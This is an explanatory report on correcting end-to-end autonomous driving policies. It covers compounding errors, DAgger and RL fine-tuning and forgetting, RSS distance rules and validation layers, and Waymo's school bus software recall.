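None of the 24 main runs produced a planner measurably better than the one it started from. The small gains in the table are within the uncertainty of a test with 56 scenarios. When Li and colleagues tested eight of the updated planners on 630 scenarios, all eight scored lower than the originals. Forgetting can't be the only reason, because training on all seven groups at once didn't produce a better planner either.

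PlanTF's closed-loop score fell in all 12 of its runs, but in 6 of them its plans ended up closer than before to the human paths in the recordings. Diffusion Planner showed no such improvement on recordings. Both planners receive lists of objects instead of camera images, so the results may not carry over fully to end-to-end policies, although camera-based policies can show the same mismatch between tests on recordings and closed-loop tests.

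### Why small errors compound

A cloned policy is trained on few examples of recovering after drifting off course, so one small error can lead to another. If the car enters a junction pointing two degrees too far right, the policy's next plan is a little less reliable and may turn the car further from the path a human driver would take.

A simple worst case shows how quickly this can add up. A policy makes ten decisions a second and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong as long as it is in familiar situations. If it always recovers at once, a 20-second drive contains 0.2 wrong decisions on average. If it never recovers, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, and the average rises to about 19. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first number but raises the second to about 70. In general, for an error rate ε and T decisions, the averages are

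εT with immediate recovery, and about εT²/2 without recovery

where the second formula holds as long as εT is small. Real policies recover from some mistakes, so they fall in between.

In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of the camera-based policy TransFuser on human recordings from AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs real scenes and renders them from wherever the policy drives. The average distance between its plans and the human paths fell from 4.34 to 0.60 metres, but its score when it drove by itself also fell, from 26.5% to 12.8%. The same training raised the score of a weaker policy, VaVAM, from 3.9% to 25.2%, so more human recordings can still be useful.

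### Labelling the policy's own mistakes

Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, adds the missing situations to the training data. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and an expert labels each state it reaches with what it should do from there. Developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and let it drive again. The aim is to minimise

the average of ℓ(π(s), y*(s)) over the states s that the policy π reaches

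where y*(s) is the expert's answer and ℓ measures how far the policy's answer is from it. Behaviour cloning uses the same kind of loss but averages it over states that human drivers reached. With DAgger, the policy learns to recover "from the states it actually visits", as *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) puts it.

The expert has to label a very large number of states, so researchers often use another program as the expert. In *OPTED*, it is a teacher network that receives an exact map and the positions of all road users. The teacher learned to drive by reinforcement learning in a simulator that doesn't render images, so its many attempts took little compute. After the two policies were fine-tuned on the teacher's labels, TransFuser's score in AlpaSim rose from 26.5% to 41.8% and VaVAM's from 3.9% to 37.1%.

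But TransFuser also caused collisions in 23.4% of scenes, up from 10.2%. This may be because a car that used to leave the road early now drives far enough to meet other traffic. VaVAM's collision rate fell from 18.6% to 13.5%, so the method doesn't always increase collisions.

A teacher with more information than the policy can also give labels that the policy can't learn to reproduce. If a parked lorry hides a pedestrian, the teacher brakes for her, but she doesn't appear in the policy's camera image. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) lists this among the known problems of DAgger in driving, along with experts that take over from the policy too early or too late. Its method simulates candidate plans a short time ahead to decide when the expert should step in and what it should do. On Bench2Drive, the method raised the success rate of the SimLingo policy by six percentage points.

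### Hard cases, adapters and a gate

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) present a method called R2SE in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. It keeps the original policy and uses a corrected version only in some scenes. They tested it on a version of the scoring planner Hydra-MDP.

They first ran the planner on its training data and ranked the clips by difficulty. Difficulty depends mainly on how low the planner's PDMS is, with small additions for perception errors and for uncertainty about which path to choose. They then selected the hardest 1% of clips.

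Liu and colleagues then froze the planner and trained six adapters on these clips by reinforcement learning. A simulation scored the planner's candidate paths for each clip, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. To limit forgetting, they mixed in ordinary clips and kept part of the original imitation training.

On the road, a gate would choose between the original and the adapted planner for each scene. It measures how much the six adapters disagree and compares this with their disagreement on the hard clips. Relatively high disagreement suggests that the scene resembles a hard case, and the published algorithm then uses the adapted planner. The paper's text describes the reverse, with the original planner used when the adapters are uncertain. At the setting that worked best, each planner handled half of the test scenes.

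The table shows what the parts of the method contributed on NAVSIM. "Penalties" are extra training costs for unsafe, uncomfortable or slow paths.

| Version | No at-fault collision | Staying on the road | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 98.1 | 95.3 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| Imitation and penalties | 98.7 | 96.8 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Reinforcement learning and penalties, no imitation | 99.0 | 96.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
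| Imitation, penalties and reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 97.0 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| The same with the gate | 99.0 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 91.6 |

Without imitation, the planner avoided more collisions but made less progress than before, so part of its safety came from driving too cautiously. With imitation and penalties in place, reinforcement learning added only 0.4 points, while the gate added 1.9. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the old planner available. The reward consists of the same terms as the PDMS, so Liu and colleagues trained the planner for the test they used to judge it. Errors in NAVSIM also have only four seconds to compound.

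R2SE needs few failures to learn from. Training on about 500 clips with a PDMS of zero, less than half a percent of the data, gave a score of 91.2. Selecting the hardest 10% of clips instead of the hardest 1% lowered the score to 90.9, perhaps because many of the added clips weren't difficult.

### How much did the planner forget?

Liu and colleagues also measured forgetting as the share of test scenes in which the score fell below its previous value. R2SE had the lowest rate of the methods they compared, 41% lower than full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. EWC protected the planner's general behaviour well but left the largest share of hard cases unsolved, a weakness one would expect of a method that makes important weights hard to change. Its PDMS was only 88.6. Repeated reinforcement learning without protection against forgetting lowered the PDMS by 3.1 to 7.3 points.

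Too much reinforcement learning can also undo its own gains. The vision-language-action model in *MindDrive* (2025) drove best after two rounds of this training, and further rounds reduced its success rate from 55% to 45%. Its developers attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting.

In the CARLA simulator, R2SE raised another policy's overall success rate on Bench2Drive from 67.3% to 69.5%. Success improved in four of the five skill groups, including emergency braking (from 83% to 90%), but fell in merging (from 59% to 53%).

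Two older policies, VAD and TCP, had more mixed results on especially difficult scenarios. In the table, a higher infraction score means fewer or less serious violations.

| Policy and scenarios | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, overtaking | 54% → 84% | 0.67 → 0.56 | 28.6 → 47.3 |
| VAD, aggressive drivers and accidents | 58% → 85% | 0.77 → 0.48 | 44.0 → 41.2 |
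| TCP, overtaking | 49% → 77% | 0.42 → 0.49 | 15.8 → 38.2 |
| TCP, aggressive drivers and accidents | 75% → 89% | 0.34 → 0.61 | 23.9 → 55.2 |

VAD's infraction score could be expected to fall somewhat, because a car that no longer gets stuck drives farther and has more opportunities to break rules. If VAD had kept breaking them at its old rate per distance, the longer drives would have lowered the score to roughly 0.54 in overtaking and 0.68 in the accident scenarios. The actual score in overtaking was close to that estimate, at 0.56, but the score in the accident scenarios was much lower, at 0.48, so VAD probably drove more dangerously there. Liu and colleagues call the increase in infractions marginal, which understates it in the accident scenarios.

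### Forgetting what rare objects look like

A vision-language model starts with broad knowledge from images and text unrelated to driving. Developers use such models partly because the models may recognise objects missing from the driving data, such as an animal or a fallen rock. Fine-tuning on driving can erase this ability. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a driving model that overlooks kerbs and rocks its base model had recognised, and then plans an unsafe path.

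To measure the loss, they collected about 180,000 driving scenes from 15 sources and selected 1,000 with unusual objects. A model has to name the noteworthy objects in each image. Another language model compares the answer with a list checked by people, and gives 1 point for an object the model clearly perceived, 0.5 for a vague mention and 0 for a miss. The retention rate is

retention = average score after fine-tuning / average score before fine-tuning

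The driving model RecogDrive-8B scored 41.3 out of 100, compared with 55.2 for its base model, so it kept about three quarters of this ability. Four models fine-tuned on a single dataset kept only 32–54%. Mao and colleagues conclude that varied training data reduces forgetting, and it probably helps. But WiseAD, which was trained on three datasets, kept only 30%. The models also differ in size and starting point.

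A comparison of methods on one model, Qwen2.5VL-3B, is easier to interpret.

| Version | Noteworthy objects | Retention | Questions about traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.8 | 100% | 28.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA adapter | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Several adapters with a gate | 27.4 | 74.4% | 35.0 |
| The same with learned prompts | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

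Training a single LoRA adapter caused almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning and also made the model worse at answering questions about traffic. The last row shows the Driving Expert Adapter, the remedy Mao and colleagues propose. It stores a set of learned prompts (vectors placed in front of the model's input) and selects those that best fit the question. A small network also chooses among several LoRA adapters for different kinds of scene. The model's original weights stay fixed.

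They describe this as moving the adaptation from the weights to the prompt, but most of the improvement in retention came from the gated adapters. The prompts raised retention by another 4.6 percentage points, and the model still lost about a fifth of its ability to name noteworthy objects.

The benchmark measures what a model writes about a scene, not how it drives. A fine-tuned model may mention fewer objects because its training data contained shorter answers, even if it still recognises them. The opposite error is also possible, because a model can name a rock correctly and still drive into it.

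### Policies that can't turn

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving policies could make ordinary left and right turns of about 90 degrees. The 269 turns come from AlpaSim and two other simulators that reconstruct real scenes, Odyssey and HUGSIM. A car fails if, for example, it leaves the road, causes a collision, stalls or doesn't take the turn, but not if it runs a red light. The table compares four released policies and the recorded human drives.

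| Policy | NAVSIM score (EPDMS) | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On NAVSIM's own turns, the same four policies planned successfully 86–95% of the time, even under a stricter rule. NAVSIM starts every plan on or near the human driver's path, and in about half of its turns the car is already turning. A policy that plans to go straight at the start of a turn often stays on the road for the whole four seconds and loses few points.

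The failures are consistent with compounding errors. When garage planned from positions on the human path inside AlpaSim junctions, 2–3% of its plans were off by more than a metre two seconds ahead. When it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving, 12% were.

The direction of the car matters more than its exact position. Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the junction entry, on turns that three policies normally passed. The policies then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns, depending on the policy, but only when the car was rotated to one particular side. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. They also corrected the heading of each plan, typically by less than two degrees, during 71 turns that had failed. This rescued 36 of the turns, while corrections in a random direction rescued 3.

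### Training 5% of the weights

Gao and colleagues then taught a policy to turn at junctions. They started from the model in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows other cars but isn't designed for such turns. They froze the part that processes images and trained the remaining layers and a small adapter for the route, about 5% of the weights.

Training on human recordings raised the share of AlpaSim turns the policy passed from 19% to 51%. DAgger then raised it to 76%. During DAgger, the policy drove in simulation while a program with access to the map labelled each state with a path back to the human driver's line. The policy also improved from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although it wasn't trained in either simulator. Of Odyssey's 100 scenes, 68 come from drives that also supplied training data, but Gao and colleagues found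 no measurable advantage on those scenes.

Leaving out the states from the policy's own driving lowered performance by 9 to 15 percentage points on the three benchmarks. Removing a layer of hand-written speed rules around the policy lowered its general AlpaSim score but not the share of turns it passed. The policy's ability to turn therefore came from the training, not the rules.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe what appears to be the same policy and how they protected its old skills. In the first stage of the final training, only about 12 of the 128 examples in each training step came from the policy's own driving. About 26 were retention examples, which are ordinary recordings with the new route and motion inputs switched off and the original model's plan as the target. Training also penalised the network for changing its other outputs, such as its estimate of the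 vehicle ahead. By the end, the trained weights had moved by only 3.9%.

The retrained model still seems able to follow other cars. At-fault front collisions ended 15 of its 433 test scenes, compared with 38 for the original model, even though the original often stalled and so had fewer chances to hit anything. This result depends partly on a speed rule that uses the retained estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without the rule, such collisions ended 76 scenes.

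### A repair that didn't carry over

The policy still failed a quarter of the AlpaSim turns and about half of the others. Small heading errors seemed to be the cause, so Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on recovery data. They pushed the simulated car off its path at junctions, labelled the way back to that path, and used these examples for a quarter of the training.

The repair worked on the errors it targeted. The new policy completed 23 of 27 turns in which the researchers pushed the car off course, compared with 14 for a control trained without the new data. But it didn't improve on turns it drove without being pushed. On HUGSIM, it passed 34% of the turns, compared with 52% for the control. Compared turn by turn, its pass rate was 16.8 percentage points lower, a drop that a developer would have missed by testing only the 27 pushed turns.

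The policy had learned to correct its position by relying more on the route input. The route was accurate when Gao and colleagues collected the recovery data, so following it was an easy way to return to the lane. When they shifted the route by 1.75 metres, the new policy's plan moved by 38% of that distance, and the control's by 17%. Odyssey supplies a rough route that can lie metres outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the earlier policy had driven cleanly, the new one drove 2 cleanly with this route and 11 with an accurate one.

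This explains the failures on those Odyssey turns but may not explain the loss on HUGSIM, which provides no route. The HUGSIM result also comes from a single training run, although the loss was about as large compared with two other controls.

### Why the control must train for just as long

Gao and colleagues next tried to remove the policy's dependence on the route. They collected more recovery data and shifted the route in two thirds of the simulated drives, while the labels still led back to the true lane. After this training, the policy followed a shifted route no more than the control did. It also appeared to turn better on Odyssey. Two versions of the training, each repeated from three starting policies, gained 8 and 9 percentage points there.

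However, fine-tuning both gives the policy new data and trains it for longer, so a comparison with the starting policy can't separate the two effects. To measure the effect of the extra training alone, a control must train for the same number of steps without the new data. The table shows this effect for one of the fine-tuned policies, which had trained for another 12,000 steps.

| Compared with | Difference in Odyssey turns passed |
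|---|---|
| The policy it started from | +4.0 points |
| A control trained for another 6,000 steps | +9.3 points |
| A control trained for another 12,000 steps | 0.0 points |

The new data seemed to help considerably when compared with the shorter control. But the longer control did equally well without any new data, so Gao and colleagues no longer attribute the gain to the shifted routes. They had an equally long control for only one of the three starting policies, and the uncertainty in the last row is more than eight points in either direction. The new data may therefore still have helped or harmed the policy by several points.

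## Can rules around the policy correct it without retraining?

Fine-tuning can make a policy lose old skills because it changes weights the policy uses in many situations. Developers can instead leave the weights unchanged and put a validation layer around the policy. For the early left turn, this layer could compare how long the turn takes with how soon the van will arrive, and make the car wait if the margin is too small.

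While the rule layer accepts the policy's paths, the car drives exactly as it did before. Developers can also run a new check on recorded drives and list every plan it would have rejected. What happens after a rejection is harder to predict, because the car is then in a situation that the policy's own plan would not have led to.

### Ways to overrule a policy

A filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes it if necessary. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) describes its three parts: a monitor that evaluates the action, a fallback policy that can bring the vehicle to safety, and a scheme for deciding what to do instead. The monitor must predict beyond the next moment, because a car that is 30 metres from a wall but needs 50 metres to stop hasn't hit anything yet, and it is already too late to intervene. The monitor therefore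 accepts an action only if the fallback could still keep the car safe afterwards. If the car starts in a safe state and every accepted action leads to another safe state, it stays safe whatever the policy proposes. This guarantee holds only if the filter's assumptions about things like tyre grip and free space are true.

A selector chooses among several paths. A trajectory-scoring system could discard every candidate that fails a check, then drive the best of the rest.

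A fallback planner generates new paths when the policy's path fails. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested one on a real car in San Francisco. Their system checks the policy's path for physical feasibility, traffic violations and likely collisions. If the path fails any check, a hand-written planner proposes paths along the lane for keeping the car's speed, keeping its distance or making an emergency stop. The system applies the same checks to these paths and selects the acceptable one closest to the original.

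Developers can also run a complete second driving stack in parallel, with its own perception and planning. This costs more, but the second stack may recognise a pedestrian that the first one missed.

### What companies disclose

Waymo calls its AI-based validation layer a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so an engineer can't necessarily read it like a list of rules or prove that it works. In its posts, Waymo doesn't report how often the layer rejects a path or what the car does after a rejection.

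In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car with driver assistance, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end driving system alongside a classical one, with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution (Kani, *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech that a "policy and safety evaluator" lets the end-to-end system drive when it is confident about the situation and otherwise switches to the classical one, which he called fully traceable (transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, 2026). He didn't explain how the evaluator measures confidence, which matters because a policy can be confident and wrong.

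Mobileye uses three systems. The Primary and the Fallback each plan a path, while the Guardian only checks whether the Primary's path is safe. If the Guardian rejects that path, the car follows the Fallback's path. Mobileye uses this arrangement because a majority vote works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to brake, but not when three systems give three different positions for the lane.

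Wayve has disclosed the least. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the design must remain end-to-end but also be "functionally safe". Understanding AI could find no details of how Wayve's "safety expert sub-system" works. Wayve has also written about an "Emergency Reflex" whose latent representations it improves through simulation, which sounds more like another learned component than a set of readable rules.

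### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, is a set of driving rules precise enough for mathematical proof. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases these rules on five common-sense principles, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Do not cut-in recklessly". Mobileye builds its driving policy on RSS, but other developers can use it as an external check because the rules apply to a car's behaviour regardless of how the car produces it.

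The rule for following another car in the same direction assumes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − v_f² / (2·B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

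Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.375 = 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 metres per second.
- It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
- The front car stops after 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres. The table shows how much the gap depends on the assumed braking.

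| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 68 m |

In the last row, the rear car must treat the car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic couldn't flow under this assumption. But a weaker assumption can be wrong. If the rear car keeps a gap of 43 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car can hit it at about 6 m/s in the worst case.

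They want regulators to help set these values, because the values determine which mistakes by other drivers a car must be prepared for. In a later proposal, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) also ask manufacturers to be open about where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the rear car its response time and then requires it to brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If the car has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car takes each dangerous period in turn. A period begins as soon as the gap stops being safe, which is early enough for the required braking to prevent a collision. The same argument then applies to the next period.

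Outsiders can check a rule this explicit. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation of the distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars following the RSS rules for distance along the lane don't collide. The proof applies to a model of the cars' motion and doesn't show that a real car measures the gap correctly.

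The choice of rules also affects whether they conflict. Under RSS, a car can calculate an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would fail if a car also had to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

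### How much a filter helps

Vitelli and colleagues measured the effect of their fallback layer in closed-loop simulation, where other road users could brake for the car. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Learned planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

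Passiveness events, in which the car drove much more slowly than the human driver and fell behind, increased by 63 per 1,000 miles, while collisions fell by 87. Some of the extra slowness may have been necessary to avoid those collisions, so the increase doesn't show how often the layer intervened unnecessarily.

Simple checks don't always help this much. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) tested four basic safeguards on a frozen, camera-only version of TransFuser. The safeguards keep a stationary car stopped, release it when the vehicle ahead leaves, stop it behind other road users and keep its path on the predicted road. Across 3,625 simulated scenes of five seconds each, the planner alone left the road or caused a collision in 103. Adding the safeguards reduced that only to 90. The average score also fell, from 0.936 to 0.924, because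 cars held at a standstill made less progress.

On a separate test set of 1,000 scenes, the same safeguards raised the score from 0.921 to 0.971 and more than doubled the distance between incidents. Whether such rules improve driving overall therefore depends heavily on which situations the test includes.

Shu and colleagues also added six small refinements, each based on individual incidents. These removed ten incidents from the scenes they were based on, but none of the 25 incidents in 1,791 other scenes. A rule written for one reported failure may therefore do little to prevent others, even if it fully fixes the original.

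Training a copy of the planner's last stage to keep away from road edges achieved more. A preliminary version of this copy, together with the refinements, reduced the number of scenes with an incident from 90 to 57, and the final system reduced it to 45. The original planner remains available, and a hand-written gate controls when the copy is used. This kept most side effects out of scenes that didn't need the new training. In 4,073 development scenes where the gate never selected the preliminary copy, 99.8% of the results stayed the same.

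### False interventions

A false intervention occurs when the validation layer overrules a safe plan. Even an accurate checker can make many of these if the policy is usually right. Suppose a policy produces ten plans a second, of which one in a million is unsafe, and a checker catches 99% of the unsafe plans but wrongly rejects one safe plan in 10,000. In a million plans, it makes about one correct intervention and 100 false ones. The checker would overrule a safe plan about once every 17 minutes on average, although the false rejections would probably come in clusters because successive plans are similar.

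The RSS distance rule can cause needless braking even when every measurement is correct. If a car follows another at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the rule with b = 4 and B = 8 makes it brake. Once it has slowed to between 17 and 18 metres per second, 30 metres is enough. But in dense traffic, another driver may move into the growing gap, and the car then has to brake again.

Stricter filters can also create new dangers. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared filters in 120 simulated scenarios, using a learned driving controller that was deliberately biased toward accelerating too much. A filter that assumed worst-case behaviour from other drivers had the fewest violations of its safety rule, but its car covered the least distance and spent significant time off the drivable surface.

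Borquez and Fisac measured the cost of strictness with a small simulated racing car. Their filter uses the rule

h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ·h(now)

where h is the car's clearance from the track boundary along its best escape manoeuvre. The clearance may therefore shrink by at most a fraction γ at each step. With one metre of clearance, a strict setting of γ = 0.08 allows a loss of 8 centimetres and a permissive setting of 0.55 allows 55. The filter assumes a dry track, and the table also shows what happened on a slippery one. Each version drove 60 laps per track condition.

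| Version | Crashes, dry | Average lap, dry | Crashes, slippery | Average lap, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusts to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

On the dry track, where the filter's assumptions held, even the permissive setting prevented every crash, but laps took almost 30% longer than the few the unfiltered policy completed. On the slippery track, the guarantee no longer applied, and only the strict setting's extra margin protected the car.

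The last version becomes stricter when the policy's sensor readings look unfamiliar, but it can't detect a slippery surface. It worked because the unfamiliar places were sharp corners, where the lack of grip was also most dangerous. It would not become stricter on a gentle, familiar-looking bend covered in ice.

### New behaviour from an unchanged policy

An intervention can put the car in a situation that was rare in the policy's training. Suppose a filter stops the car because of a shadow. If the policy has learned the shortcut of braking whenever the car's speed is zero, it may keep the car stopped after the filter releases it, so that together they cause a long stop that neither would have caused alone.

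The policy and the rules around it can also block each other permanently. Suppose a parked van fills the car's lane. A traffic-law check rejects every path across the solid centre line, and a collision check rejects every path that stays in the lane. Rejections don't change the policy, so it keeps proposing to go around the van and the car stays put. An engineer could add an exception for parked vehicles, but the checker would then have to distinguish a parked van from one waiting at a red light.

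Stopping isn't always safe either, and in a live traffic lane it can be deadly. In Shu and colleagues' simulations, 541 scenes began with the car held at a standstill, and in 76 of them the vehicle behind ran into it. Those vehicles followed recorded paths and couldn't brake, so real drivers would avoid many of these collisions. Shu and colleagues added another rule that lets the car creep forward by up to 3.5 metres if a separate detector finds at least 8 metres of free road. This cut these collisions to 39, but it made safety depend on the new detector. In tests, the detector reported a free road in 3 of 1,334 images with a vehicle less than five metres ahead.

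Developers can train a policy together with its filter so that the policy learns what happens after the filter overrides it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes this method for robots, which learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. But this means retraining the policy instead of leaving its original weights unchanged.

### A checker can't protect what it doesn't detect

The RSS formula needs the distance and speed of the car ahead. If the perception system misses that car, the rule has no gap to check and allows a path straight through the car, even if the rule itself has been proved correct.

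The road guard in Shu and colleagues' system, which moves a path away from places that the planner's map marks as off the road, often failed for this reason. When the car with the basic safeguards left the road, the map usually didn't show the road edge it crossed, and the guard acted in only 27 of 113 cases. The map also doesn't represent cyclists, so a check that relies only on the map can't protect them.

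This weakness can go unnoticed in simulation. Vitelli and colleagues' fallback layer uses the same perception output as the learned planner, and their simulation replays recordings of that output. If perception missed a pedestrian, that pedestrian would be absent from the planner's input, the safety check and the collision count. The 95% reduction in collisions therefore measures only how well the layer corrects bad plans when perception has detected the objects involved.

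### How independent must the checker be?

Whether rules can correct the policy without retraining depends on the fault. If the policy detects a van and turns anyway, a rule-based checker with the same list of objects can reject the turn. If the van is missing from the list, the checker needs another source of information.

By this standard, it is unclear how independent Waymo's layer is. Waymo calls the layer separate and independent, but describes a driving model in which one decoder generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the decoder or its input data could affect both the path and the check. Waymo doesn't disclose whether the layer also processes its own sensor data.

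Mobileye's calculation for its three systems shows how much independence is worth. Suppose the Primary, the Guardian and the Fallback each fail in 1 of 1,000 situations. The car follows a bad path only if at least two of them fail together:

- The Primary and the Guardian fail, so the car follows the Primary's bad path.
- The Primary and the Fallback fail, so the Guardian correctly rejects one bad path but the car follows another.
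- The Guardian and the Fallback fail, so the car gives up a good path for a bad one.

If the failures are independent, each pair fails together in about one in a million situations, for a total of about three in a million. Mobileye states the general result that if each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of ε². But if low sun causes the Guardian to fail in one in ten of the situations where the Primary fails, that pair alone fails together in 100 out of a million situations, more than 30 times the original total.

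BMW used a similar calculation to explain the safety case for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate that the combination fails about 11 times in a million. Testing the sensors separately takes about a hundredth of the data that a black-box test would need, but only if the camera, lidar and radar fail independently. They assume this only for a first analysis.

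Greater independence can also increase the number of false interventions. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several designs and notes that two separate perception systems often differ in ways that don't matter. For example, one may place a kerb slightly closer than the other. If every such difference triggers the fallback, the car stops too often. Combining the two systems' estimates of free space reduces these stops, but risks making the systems so dependent on each other that they share faults.

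A design in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) gives the fallback a perception path that doesn't use AI. This path can't share errors that come from training a neural network, but it can still fail along with the main system if a sensor is dirty or a pedestrian is hidden from view.

Developers can measure how often the Primary and the Guardian fail together instead of assuming they never do. If the Guardian works in all of 30 situations where the Primary failed, developers can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in ten of the Primary's failures. If the Primary fails once in 1,000 situations, finding those 30 failures takes about 30,000 situations. Developers would need about three million situations to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the Primary's failures are shared, which is the rate expected if the two systems failed independently.

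## What has happened when deployed fleets were patched?

Some faults are discovered only after the cars are on public roads. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in a vehicle or its software must report the defect, the remedy and the sequence of events to the road safety agency NHTSA. This counts as a recall even if the company fixes the fault with a software download.

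Recall reports are the most detailed public accounts of how companies correct their driving systems. But the companies write the reports themselves, often within days or weeks of an update, when it is too early to tell whether the correction has worked. Evidence of whether it worked comes later, from investigators and from video recorded by other people.

### New predictions and a fault at school buses

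Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this behaviour to the effect of a software release on features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the behaviour before. The release, dated 20 August, reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the driving system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

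An update to one part of the system had therefore made another part misbehave, much as a planner can fail when engineers change the perception it has adapted to. Waymo doesn't disclose whether the prediction method or the features that use it are learned, and two hand-written rules could conflict in the same way.

The first case Waymo knows of happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. The update reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the update, the system no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

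This explanation may be incomplete. Waymo describes cars that had stopped or were stopping and then drove on, but the safety researcher Phil Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards, according to Education Week (2026), and the August release can't have caused any that happened before it.

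### Violations after the update

A lawyer for the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five of 19 recorded violations came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). These five cases don't show that the fix failed, because the rollout only began that day and the cars may still have been running the old software.

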